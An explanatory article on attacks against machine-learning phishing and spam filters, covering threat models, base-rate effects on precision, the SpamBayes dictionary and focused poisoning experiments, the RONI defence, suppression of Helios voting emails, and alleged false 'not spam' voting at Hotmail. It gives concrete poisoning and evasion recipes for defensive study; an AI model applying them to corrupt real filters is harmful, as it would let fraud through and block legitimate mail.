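# Attacks on phishing detection classifiers: poisoned feedback, evasion and threshold manipulation

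## How a phishing filter decides, and what an attacker can reach

Phishing is fraud in which the sender of a message poses as a bank, an employer or a supplier to obtain a password or a payment, or to get the recipient to open a harmful link. Mail providers and companies defend against it with phishing filters, which examine each email before the recipient sees it. Most filters contain a classifier, a program that learns from messages labelled malicious or legitimate to score how likely a new one is to be malicious. The filter quarantines any message that scores above a set threshold, holding it back from the recipient until someone reviews or releases it or a new scan clears it. The other messages go to the inbox.

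Spam filters do the same job for unwanted mail in general, and much of the research on phishing filters began with them. That literature calls legitimate mail "ham". Both kinds of filter must judge text written by senders who want it misclassified. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) traces the weakness to an assumption many learning methods share, that the mail a classifier meets in use comes from the same distribution as the mail it learned from. A sender who can alter either the training mail or the mail being classified can break that assumption.

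### One message on its way to the inbox

*PhishSigma++* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an anonymised phishing email sent to an employee, Alice, under the display name "HarborView IT Service Desk". It warns her that she will lose full use of her mailbox unless she confirms her settings that day. The link text looks like an address at her company, but the link leads to the attacker's address. The email has no attachment. It goes only to Alice, so a filter cannot recognise it as one of many copies.

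Before the filter examines any of that text, the receiving server checks where the connection comes from. In Microsoft's filter for organisations, Defender for Office 365, the first of four phases blocks or slows connections from network addresses and domains with a bad reputation. *The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, describes how Gmail kept a running count of the spam and legitimate mail from each network address and domain, and sent mail from the worst sources straight to spam. Senders can partly control the reputation they are judged on. An attacker can use a new domain, which has no bad record but no good one either, or send from a free mail service and benefit from its good reputation, which the paper reports spammers were already doing.

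The filter then parses the email into headers, body, links and attachments. The attacker wrote nearly everything in Alice's email. Shang and colleagues list the parts an attacker controls as the subject line, the body, the display name, the links and a few technical headers such as Reply-To, which sets where replies go. Other headers come from machines that the attacker does not run. Relaying servers add "Received" lines, and the receiving system records the results of three authentication checks, as Microsoft's *Anti-spam message headers in cloud organizations* describes. SPF checks the sending machine against a list that the domain's owner publishes. DKIM verifies a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks that one of those results matches the domain in the visible From address, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

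An attacker can register a domain, publish correct records for it and pass all three authentication checks, so a pass is evidence of where a message came from but hardly any evidence of good intent. Shang and colleagues treat the authentication results as outside the attacker's control, which is right for a forged address at somebody else's domain but not for a domain the attacker has registered.

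Feature extraction then turns the parsed message into numbers. Many filters count words, but PhishSigma++ extracts 40 types of item, such as brand names, sender domains and link targets. It measures how closely the items of each type match those of every other type on a scale from 0 to 1, producing a grid of 1,600 numbers. In Alice's email, the brand name and the sender's domain barely overlap, so the value for that pair is about 0.05. An analyst could write a rule that flags any value up to 0.1, but the trained classifier learns a weight for each pair and adds the weighted values into a score.

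An attacker-controlled feature is any property of a message that the classifier uses and the sender can set. The sender fully controls wording and markup, but only partly controls the mismatch between brand and domain. To remove the mismatch, the attacker would have to use HarborView's real domain, which would fail authentication, or drop HarborView's name, which would spoil the lure.

An attacker has the least control over the recipient's email history. Microsoft's filter keeps a record of each user's usual correspondents to catch strangers who use a familiar name, and it can attach a warning to the first message from a new address. An attacker can get around this by taking over a real correspondent's account, which already has a genuine history with the recipient.

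The system compares the final score with a threshold, which the vendor or an administrator sets by weighing the harm of missing a phishing email against the harm of losing a legitimate one. The sender normally sees neither number. The verdict and local settings determine what happens to the email. Microsoft always quarantines email it rates as "high confidence phishing", and the recipient can at most ask for its release. Organisations keep quarantined spam for 1 to 30 days, after which the system permanently deletes it. Microsoft's default is 15 days.

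If the email reaches Alice, she may report it. An analyst then checks whether she is right, although some organisations use a triage agent (a language-model system that judges reported messages and closes or escalates them). The system can then pull copies out of other mailboxes, and her report may become a label in the next round of training. Gmail used clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" both to compute reputations and to learn new rules. An attacker with no mailbox at the provider has no say over the labels, but one who opens a thousand free mailboxes can click as often as a thousand customers. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers were creating accounts by the thousand, though they did so to send mail.

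### Counting the errors

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter treats as malicious, and a false negative is a malicious message that it treats as legitimate. Recall is the share of malicious messages that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are malicious. Recall and precision can differ widely because precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are malicious.

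Suppose a company receives 100,000 messages, 500 of them phishing. Its filter catches 95% of the phishing messages and flags 1% of legitimate mail by mistake.

| | Flagged | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Legitimate | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Precision is 475 out of 1,470, or about 32%. Two of every three messages in quarantine are innocent, although the filter errs on only one legitimate message in a hundred. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

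precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the company cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1%, precision rises to about 83%. If phishing made up half of all mail, the original filter would reach 99% precision with the same settings. Many experiments use balanced collections of email, so the precision they measure does not carry over to an ordinary inbox. Shang and colleagues, for example, tested on 14,571 malicious and 14,571 benign emails. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a filter that delivered everything would classify 99.5% of messages correctly, compared with 98.98% for the filter in the table.

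Operators therefore keep the false-positive rate very low. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006) observed that users worry much more about losing good mail than about receiving spam, while the usual training methods optimise overall accuracy. When they trained filters specifically for low false-positive rates, for instance by giving good mail more weight, the filters missed up to 40% less spam at the same false-positive rate.

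The table also shows two different ways an attacker can do harm. One is to get a phishing email past the filter, as happened with 25 of them. The other is to raise the false-positive rate. If it rises from 1% to 2%, the filter quarantines another 995 innocent messages and precision falls to 19%, even though no additional phishing emails reach an inbox.

### A classification of attacks

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks by three properties, the first of which is influence. In a causative attack, which most later writers call poisoning, the attacker corrupts the examples, labels or feedback from which the classifier learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker leaves the training alone and exploits mistakes that the trained classifier already makes. The main form of exploratory attack is evasion, which means changing a message so that the classifier misclassifies it.

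Attacks also differ in the damage they do. An integrity attack gets malicious messages delivered, while an availability attack gets legitimate messages blocked or makes the filter too troublesome to use. Finally, an attack can be targeted at a particular message or person, or it can be indiscriminate, though the taxonomy treats this property more as a spectrum than as two separate categories. Together, the properties give eight types of attack, each of which can be illustrated with an invented phishing case.

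| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Training, targeted | Before sending one fake invoice, a fraudster mails the company harmless notes in the same vocabulary, so that retraining ties those words to ham. | A bidder sends junk full of a rival's name and project terms, so that the filter learns to hold the rival's tender. |
| Training, indiscriminate | A gang marks its own phishing "not spam" from many mailboxes, to help any of its later campaigns. | A saboteur sends junk full of everyday business words until ordinary mail lands in quarantine. |
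| Inputs only, targeted | A fraudster rewords one fake payroll notice until it gets past the filter. | An attacker signs a finance clerk up for thousands of newsletters, and the bank's fraud warning disappears among them. |
| Inputs only, indiscriminate | A gang tries many versions of a parcel notice and sends out whichever gets through. | An attacker floods a company with image-heavy mail that takes the filter a long time to process, and all mail arrives late. |

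Real attacks are not spread evenly across the table. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote that spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be integrity attacks that did not interfere with training. Barreno and colleagues found few examples of availability attacks on a classifier without influence over its training, and suspected that anyone who only wants to disrupt a service has easier ways to do it. The newsletter flood supports their suspicion, because it works just as well against a mailbox with no classifier.

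Huang and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might want a filter to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps losing good mail may switch the filter off, which lets the spam through as well, or a dishonest business may want to stop a competitor from receiving orders. They also describe a third kind of damage, the loss of privacy, in which an attacker uses the filter's responses to learn something confidential about its training.

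Barreno and colleagues formalize the contest as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure. The attacker then chooses a procedure for producing the messages that the trained classifier will face. In a causative attack, the attacker also chooses a procedure for tampering with the training data, and can therefore influence the classifier as well as the messages it receives. The outcome is the total loss over all the classifier's verdicts.

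The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a newer taxonomy for machine learning in general (NIST, 2025). It keeps integrity, availability and privacy, but replaces the simple question of influence with six capabilities: control over the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code; the ability to query the model; and limits on the attacker's control of labels. The label limits fit email well because an outside sender can write a message that ends up in the training data, but the recipient or an analyst decides its label. Backdoors are learned errors that appear only when a message carries a particular marker. NIST treats them as a separate class because the attacker usually has to plant the marker in training and include it in a later message. None of the six capabilities covers the threshold or the people who check the verdicts, although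 an attacker may be able to influence both.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can afford

A threat model states what a defender assumes about the attacker, starting with the attacker's goals. In phishing, these differ from the goals of bulk spam. Shang and colleagues point out that attacks on companies are often few and tailored, because one success is enough. Even with a recall of 95%, if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one message through. An attacker who learned from each failure would have a higher chance.

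A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its workings, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026) assumes a black-box attacker who can change an email's wording but cannot see the model's weights, training data or scores, and calls this a realistic approximation of how phishing authors work. Barreno and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and often something about the training data, following the custom in computer security of overestimating the opponent. Assuming a black-box attacker seems better for estimating present harm, while assuming a more knowledgeable one seems better for deciding whether to trust a defence.

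Even a black-box attacker usually has some access to the filter, because anyone can open a mailbox with a large provider, send test messages to it and see where they land. Taylor and colleagues wrote that spammers did so regularly. Sorting each user's spam folder by score would have helped people find wrongly filtered mail, but Gmail's engineers saw that spammers could also use the order to see how close their messages had come to passing the filter.

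Which changes an attacker will bother to make depends on how much effort they take. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effort for phishing websites in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*. They used a standard dataset of 11,055 sites, each described by 30 features, and scored every change to a feature by the time it takes. A change that an operator can make within a day scored one, while changes to a domain's age or traffic, which take weeks or more, scored at least four. For each phishing site that a classifier had caught, they computed the set of changes with the lowest total score that would make the classifier label the site legitimate.

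The median cost of the lowest-cost evasion was two units for all four types of classifier, whose ordinary accuracies were between 93% and 97%. More than 80% of the changes in these evasions were to three surface features. Allagan and colleagues argue that a more elaborate classifier cannot help much while such low-cost changes suffice, and that the defender has to remove or harden the features themselves. The mathematical part of their argument nearly restates its premise, as they more or less concede, so the conclusion depends mainly on the measurements. The researchers made these measurements on websites, using costs they had assigned. The ordering of the costs is plausible for email too, since rewording a message takes minutes and building a good sending record takes longer.

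Shang and colleagues padded malicious emails with large amounts of text typical of legitimate mail and measured each filter's F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. F1 fell to 0.02 for a word-counting filter and to 0.73 for a small language model trained on phishing emails. For PhishSigma++, which relies mostly on relations between headers, links and brands, it fell from 0.97 to 0.96. However, the padding was not designed to defeat PhishSigma++, and an attacker who knew how it worked would change something else.

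Disguising a message too heavily may also stop it from persuading anybody, and Barreno and colleagues expect this to limit how far senders can go.

### Why errors in quarantine stay hidden

When a phishing email gets through, the recipient may recognise and report it, which gives the filter a correct label. A legitimate email in quarantine gets no such report, because the recipient does not know it exists and the sender assumes it arrived. Taylor and colleagues found that many Gmail users hardly ever looked in their spam folder. In companies, administrators decide whether users receive notices about their quarantined mail and what they may do with it, according to Microsoft's *Quarantine policies in cloud organizations*. The lack of reports favours availability attacks, which cause the filter to block legitimate mail. If an attacker gets a supplier's invoices quarantined, the default 15-day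 retention period can run out before the supplier rings to ask about the bill.

Learning theorists call the problem apple tasting. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces the name to an example that Helmbold and colleagues published in 1992, in which a learner in a packing plant tries to recognise bad apples by their looks and finds out the truth only about the apples it tastes. Similarly, a mail filter can find out whether it judged a message correctly only if it delivers the message.

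*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves how many extra mistakes missing labels can cause. As an invented example in the spirit of that analysis, suppose a filter faces a million messages from a great many domains, and exactly one domain is honest. If the filter learned the truth about every message, it could quarantine everything by default and would err only once, on the honest domain's first email. Without labels for quarantined mail, it would never discover that error, so it has to deliver a message now and then to check whether the sender is honest.

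Suppose the filter delivers one test message from a domain after quarantining 1,000. It will wrongly hold 1,000 honest emails before it learns of its mistake, and it will deliver up to about 1,000 phishing emails as tests, one for every 1,000 or so of the million messages. That makes about 2,000 errors instead of one. With a wait of *k* messages before each test and *T* messages in all, the filter makes roughly *k* + *T*/*k* errors. This total is smallest when *k* is the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 here, so other waiting times do worse.

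Chase and Mehalel show that this growth with the square root of *T* is unavoidable for a broad class of learning problems, even when some rule available to the learner fits the data perfectly. With full feedback, the number of mistakes in the same problems would stay below a fixed limit, however long the sequence. These results describe the worst case, in which an opponent picks the messages to cause as many errors as possible, and that case is less far-fetched for phishing than for most applications.

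The theory is too optimistic in assuming that the filter always learns whether a delivered message was good or bad, because many recipients never report anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of recipients report a new kind of spam, a careless training procedure could treat most of the campaign as examples of good mail.

Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) found that such feedback can cripple simple classifiers that update only when they learn of a mistake. As a remedy, it tested active learning, in which the program chooses the messages whose labels would teach it most. This often worked better than the methods from apple-tasting theory and needed fewer labels. Few companies would deliver suspected phishing to their staff just to get those labels, so most would need reviewers to open a sample of the quarantine. Theorists have begun to study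 learners that choose what to look at. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner picks which item to judge next from a known collection, as a team working through a full quarantine can. A filter has to judge incoming mail in the order it arrives.

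## The 2008 SpamBayes experiments: corrupting a filter with ordinary spam

An attacker can make a spam filter block legitimate messages by sending it spam, if the filter learns from the mail it receives. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In the attack, the victim correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam and uses them to retrain the filter, which then learns to associate the ordinary words in them with spam.

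*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed earlier attempts to poison spam filters. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter, and its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming tried to get spam delivered instead, by flooding a filter with one-word spam that diluted the scores of all spam words. This took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages through, whereas the 2008 attack by Nelson and colleagues needed about a hundred messages. Graham-Cumming had concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real "but either impractical or defeatable".

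The experiments assume that the victim, an organisation or a single user, retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail received. The attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, and every attack message enters the training data as spam. Checking labels by hand does not stop the attack, because a careful reviewer would also label these messages as spam.

NIST classes the experiment as a white-box attack, but the simplest version requires only a guess at the language in which the victim writes.

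### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes splits a message into tokens, mostly words but also pieces of links and headers, and records whether each token occurs, not how often. Suppose the training mail contains *H* ham and *S* spam messages, and a word occurs in *h* of the ham and *s* of the spam. The word's raw score is:

*P* = *Hs* / (*Hs* + *Sh*)

When there are equal numbers of ham and spam messages, this score is the share of messages containing the word that are spam. A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to ham.

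A word that had occurred only once, in a spam message, would get a raw score of 1 on very thin evidence. SpamBayes therefore pulls every score towards a neutral 0.5. If *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word (*h* + *s*), the smoothed score under the default settings is:

*f* = (0.5 + *nP*) / (1 + *n*)

This has the same effect as adding one neutral sighting of the word, which matters a lot after one real sighting but very little after fifty.

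To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores using Ronald Fisher's statistical method for pooling independent tests. One calculation measures how strongly the tokens point to spam, and a second measures how strongly they point to ham. The message score is the average of the first result and one minus the second, so it is close to 0 or 1 when the tokens point mostly one way and near 0.5 when the two sides balance. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if it scores up to 0.15, spam if it scores above 0.9 and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues regard labeling ham "unsure" as nearly as bad as a false positive, since a user who has to search a folder of doubtful mail gains little from the filter.

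In this example, an inbox holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and an attacker adds 101 messages that all contain a particular word. The table gives the raw scores for two such words.

| The word occurs in | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ham, 2 spam | 0.09 | 0.83 | 19 |
| 500 ham, 50 spam | 0.09 | 0.23 | 500 |

Both words start out ten times as common in ham as in spam. The attack multiplies the rarer word's spam count by about fifty, from 2 to 103, but only triples the more common word's, from 50 to 151. The more common word appears in 500 ham messages, which the attacker has to outweigh. A word absent from the training data, such as the name of a new supplier, has no ham messages to offset the attack, so 101 attack messages raise its smoothed score from 0.5 to above 0.99.

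The scores of words left out of the attack fall slightly, because the total amount of spam has grown while their counts have not. The score of the rarer word in the table would fall from 0.091 to 0.089, far too little to offset the rise in the scores of the words the attack included.

The attack messages must contain a fair number of a legitimate email's words to change how the filter classifies it. For example, a legitimate email might have 20 words that count towards its score, each with the same history as the rarer word in the table. Before the attack, its score is practically 0. If 10 of those words appear in the attack messages, the score rises to about 0.3 and the filter labels the email unsure. If 15 appear, the score reaches about 0.93 and the filter labels it spam.

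### Sending the whole dictionary

Paul Graham, who popularised this type of filter, argued in 2002 that spammers could not get past it by padding their mail with innocent words, because the most useful words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person and a spammer cannot know them. An attacker who poisons the filter's training data has much less need to know them. SpamBayes uses at most 150 tokens to judge a message, but it counts all of them in training, and adding one word to an attack message does not weaken the effect of another. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best to include every possible word. Nelson (2010) acknowledges in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that the proof of this is exact only for a simplified filter without the 150-token limit.

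No message can contain every possible token, so the researchers approximated one with word lists, a method they call the dictionary attack. Their mail came from the TREC 2005 corpus, a research collection of 92,189 emails (52,790 spam and 39,399 ham) built around the mail of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus the attack messages. They then measured the errors on ham kept out of the training set, averaging over ten rounds. When they added 101 attack messages (1% of the training set), each containing the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of the ham.

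Nelson's 2010 thesis repeated the experiment with more word lists. At the same 1% contamination, the Usenet list caused 37% of ham to be misclassified, and an English dictionary of 98,568 words caused 18%. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings, so it covered about 26,600 of the corpus's tokens, compared with 16,100 for the dictionary. A list of only the 25,000 most common Usenet words, about a quarter of the dictionary's length, did as much damage as the dictionary. A simulated attack with every possible token raised the figure to 96%.

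The thesis also breaks down the errors for smaller inboxes of about 1,000 messages. Under the Usenet attack, again at 1%, the filter marked 24% of ham as spam and 29% as unsure. The share of spam it correctly marked as spam rose from 80% to 99%, so an administrator who watched only recall would have thought the filter was improving.

The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. With 204 attack messages in the 10,000-message inbox, about 2%, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, and the English dictionary version contained 7 times as many. At 1%, the attack messages still contained more than three times as many tokens as the original mail. These numbers imply that an ordinary message had fewer than 300 tokens and that each attack message was about 300 times as long.

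Justin Mason, one of the researchers behind the 2004 experiment, suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from any one message in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list (Mason, 2008). Nelson replies in the thesis that an attacker could split the dictionary over many smaller messages. That is true, but the attacker would lose most of the advantage. Under a limit of 5,000 tokens, which fewer than 1% of the collection's ham messages exceeded, the attacker would need 1,818 messages instead of 101 to put each of the 90,000 Usenet words into 101 messages, and those 1,818 would make up about 15% of the training set.

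### Blocking one particular email

An attacker who wants to block a single message can use only words likely to appear in it. To hide a rival's bid from a customer, for instance, the attacker sends that customer spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its employees. The messages in this "focused attack" can be as short as normal mail, so a size limit does not stop them.

To test it, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and trained the filter on a separate inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. They simulated the attacker's knowledge by including each word of the target in the attack with a fixed probability. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%. Even 6%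 is several times the share used in the dictionary attack.

It is hard to say how much mail the focused attack needs. In the 2008 experiment, 100 attack messages caused the filter to misclassify the target 32% of the time when the attacker guessed half of the target's words. The thesis reports a rate above 90% with 101 messages, in an inbox twice as large. Nelson had changed the procedure, giving the attacker a fixed share of each target's words and choosing only targets with more than 100 tokens. Both changes seem reasonable, and longer targets give the attacker more words to poison, but a jump this large suggests that the success rate depends heavily on which emails the attacker wants to block.

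### Testing each message before learning from it

The main defence in the 2008 paper is Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI (NIST's taxonomy expands the acronym, wrongly, as "Region of Non-Interest"). Before a message enters the training set, the defender measures what learning from it would do:

1. Draw a small training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from mail already in the pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
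3. Compare the two filters' errors on the validation set.
4. Repeat with five random draws, and discard the candidate if on average it does significant harm.

The tiny training set magnifies the effect of each candidate. Suppose it holds ten ham and ten spam messages, and a word occurs in one ham message and no spam. The word's smoothed score is 0.25, which counts as evidence of ham. Adding a single dictionary message that contains the word moves the score to 0.48, which is within the range that SpamBayes ignores. The message has the same effect on every other word it contains that had those counts.

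Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between the two figures caught all the attack messages with no false alarms. The paper's second defence, which reset the filter's thresholds after training, protected ham but left almost all spam marked unsure.

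In the larger test in Nelson's thesis, RONI again caught every dictionary-attack message, but it also rejected about 3% of the non-attack training mail. The share of ham that the filter classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam it caught rose from 80% to 87%, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had made it less accurate. RONI also has to train several filters to test each message. A more serious drawback for phishing is that RONI may reject the first examples of a new kind of attack because they look unlike earlier spam, even though those examples are the most important ones for training the filter.

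RONI mostly fails against focused attacks. It removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, the target reached the inbox only 21% of the time. The validation set contains only mail that has already arrived, but the attack targets a future email. A rival's product name that appears in none of the 50 or 100 validation messages can become a strong sign of spam without causing any errors in the test.

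Later work has not closed this gap. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues built a targeted poisoning attack that, like the focused attack, uses correctly labelled examples. They designed each example to resemble normal training data. The attack succeeded against four machine-learning systems, none of them a mail filter, and evaded several defences, including one the researchers had adapted to counter targeted attacks.

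Defences against indiscriminate poisoning have worked better. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) lets the filter model spam as two populations instead of one when that fits the data better. Almost all the attack messages then fall into the second population, so the model of real spam barely changes. Accuracy stayed around 90% with as many as 100,000 attack emails, while a standard filter's accuracy fell rapidly beyond 20,000. The method depends on the attack messages forming a recognisable group, which a handful of messages aimed at one email may not do.

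### Suppressing invitations to vote

A focused attacker has to guess the words of a future email, which is easy when the email is automated and follows a template. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz applied this idea to Helios, an online voting system that the International Association for Cryptologic Research has used to elect its board. Helios emails each voter a link, a voter ID and a password. A voter who never sees the email cannot vote, and Helios does nothing about people who don't vote.

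The researchers used Bogofilter, a filter from the same family as SpamBayes, and trained it on 11,000 messages from a collection of Enron mail and spam. They then wrote 50 attack emails of 115 words each, alternating words from the Helios templates with typical spam vocabulary. After each attack email, they retrained the filter and tested it on 12 genuine Helios messages from four invented elections. The spam scores rose steeply after the first few attack emails, and the researchers pushed official messages above Bogofilter's default spam threshold of 99%. In some cases this took fewer than 50 attack emails, even when the filter had learned from the whole collection.

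The fifty attack emails amount to less than half a percent of that training set, and each was no longer than a real Helios email, so the objection about oversized attack messages does not apply here. But the experiment covers only one filter and assumes that voters mark every attack email as spam, do not wonder where their invitation is and never look in the spam folder. Bogofilter has an optional setting that retrains it on its own classifications. With this setting on, the first assumption is unnecessary, because once the filter classifies the attack emails as spam, it learns from them without voters having to mark them.

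An attacker who could choose which voters miss their invitations could influence the result, and there might be no trace of how it happened. Jonker and colleagues propose simple countermeasures that work even if the poisoning goes undetected. Voters can add the election's email address to a list of approved senders, which overrides the learned score, and officials can announce by text message that the invitations have gone out. A company could use a similar list to protect invoices from known suppliers, provided that the filter also checks that the sender's address is genuine.

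### How much of this applies to current filters

The calculations apply most directly to filters that learn as SpamBayes does. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) names the learning component of SpamAssassin (a widely used open-source filter), the filter in the Thunderbird mail program, and Bogofilter. It adds that the damage depends on how much weight each filter gives to the learned score. SpamAssassin combines this score with many other inputs, including hand-written rules.

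SpamAssassin also restricts what it learns automatically. According to its documentation, by default it trains on a message as spam only if the message scores at least 12 points, including at least 3 from the headers and 3 from the body. The total excludes the learned score, which prevents a poisoned learner from reinforcing its own errors, as can happen in Bogofilter. A list of innocent words would probably not reach 12 points on its own, but blatant spam containing the same words might. The rule also does not apply to mail that users submit for training.

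There is little evidence that spammers have used the attack. Mason wrote in 2008 that no such attack had appeared in the four years since the earlier experiment. Nelson's thesis includes four emails received between 2006 and 2010 that contain only unrelated words and advertise nothing. Nelson considers them strong evidence that somebody was attacking colleagues' filters, but they could just as easily have been clumsy attempts at evasion that had lost their advertisement. Nelson adds that there were too few such messages to poison the filter of a provider the size of Gmail. One percent of the training mail is a hundred messages for a small firm with its own filter, but an enormous number for a large provider.

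Neural network filters do not keep a separate count for each word, so the formula cannot predict how far a hundred messages would shift them. They can still learn from mail that strangers write, a weakness Kaspersky later explored by attacking its own quarantine model.

NIST's current advice also distinguishes broad from narrow attacks. NIST considers indiscriminate poisoning usually detectable, because standard performance measures drop sharply, but calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against". Detecting even indiscriminate poisoning requires a defender to keep a set of reliably labeled legitimate messages and test the filter on it after each retraining. User complaints are a poor substitute when the missing mail is in quarantine.

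Attack mail can also enter training as ham if a user mislabels it, a case Nelson's thesis tested. The attack messages had the headers of the attacker's future spam and the text of legitimate mail, so the filter learned to trust the headers. SpamBayes failed to recognise about 10% of that spam before the attack and more than 80% after a few hundred of these messages. The attack depends on the user mislabelling the messages, which Nelson considers less likely than a user correctly marking spam. At a large provider, however, attackers can open an account and label the messages themselves. Jonker and colleagues point out that an attacker could poison a shared filter this way without writing to anyone else. They did not try their own experiment on Gmail for fear of blocking real election mail.

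## False "not spam" reports at Hotmail and Gmail

Microsoft alleged in 2010 that spammers had used millions of accounts at Hotmail, its free webmail service, to label their own mail as legitimate.

### Microsoft's case against Boris Mizhen

In June 2010, Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen of Connecticut and several associates and companies in federal court in Seattle. According to Scarrow's *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, Microsoft mainly alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate by hand.

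Microsoft (2010) explained on a company blog how such a scheme works. The spammers send a message to accounts they control, and the filter puts it in the junk folder. Hired workers log in and click "Not Spam". After enough clicks, the filter learns to treat the content as clean, and the spammers send it to the rest of Hotmail's users.

MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* gives more details from the complaint. The defendants allegedly moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate of Mizhen then told Microsoft that the messages were not spam, because statistics showed users moving them out of junk folders. Microsoft believed this and unblocked the mail. It is therefore unclear how much spam got through because the classifier had learned from the false reports, and how much because someone at Microsoft had trusted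 them.

The defendants could also track their results, because Microsoft offered bulk senders free services that reported how recipients treated their mail. *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports that Microsoft accused the defendants of enrolling under false pretences to get detailed data about their own messages. One defendant allegedly supplied verified Hotmail accounts for as little as $15 per thousand. At that price, it would have cost $3,000 to buy 200,000 accounts, enough to report 200,000 messages a day as "not spam" with one click per account.

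This account comes from Microsoft. Mizhen did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment, and it is unclear how the case ended. Microsoft had already sued Mizhen in 2003 for spamming Hotmail users, which ended with a $2 million settlement and a promise to stop. The allegation that an associate talked Microsoft into unblocking the mail is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) presented the case as a warning to developers of filters that learn from users.

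### Accounts that vote but send nothing

Microsoft's blog doubted that many spammers would go to so much trouble, but Yahoo had already seen signs that they did. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) quotes Rao and Reiley's finding that, in four months of Yahoo Mail data from 2009, users who had never cast a "spam" vote cast 63% of all "not spam" votes. Rao and Reiley call this suspicious, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because most people label very few messages, and someone who voted only once, to move a newsletter out of the spam folder, would fall into the same group.

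Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, looked for fraudulent voters in four months of votes from a large webmail provider. The provider was probably Yahoo, since two of the researchers had worked at its research arm. Spammers were using bots to control many compromised accounts, which they used to send spam and to vote "not spam" on spam the accounts received. The researchers call this a vote gaming attack. The false votes lead the filter to treat the spam as legitimate, so the network addresses that send it can keep sending for longer.

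Detectors of spam-sending accounts look at what each account sends. For example, *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) describes SpamTracker, which groups senders by the set of domains they write to. Such a system can't detect an account that only votes "not spam", because the account sends no mail. Its individual votes do not look odd either, because the button is meant for recovering mail wrongly marked as spam.

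The pattern shows up only when the provider compares accounts. Two honest users who each mark five messages "not spam" in four months will seldom choose the same obscure senders, but a thousand accounts under one spammer's control may repeatedly vote for the same ones. Ramachandran and colleagues developed a clustering method to find such groups of similar accounts. It detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false-positive rate of 0.17%, and they describe it as nearly ten times more effective than existing clustering methods at finding accounts that send spam.

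Whether 0.17% is low enough depends on the number of honest accounts. If the provider has 100 million and the rate applies to all of them, the method wrongly flags 170,000, or about 15% of the 1.1 million. That would be a serious error rate if the provider closed the flagged accounts. It matters much less if the provider only stops counting their votes, which is also fairer to people with hijacked accounts.

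### Skewing and weaponised feedback

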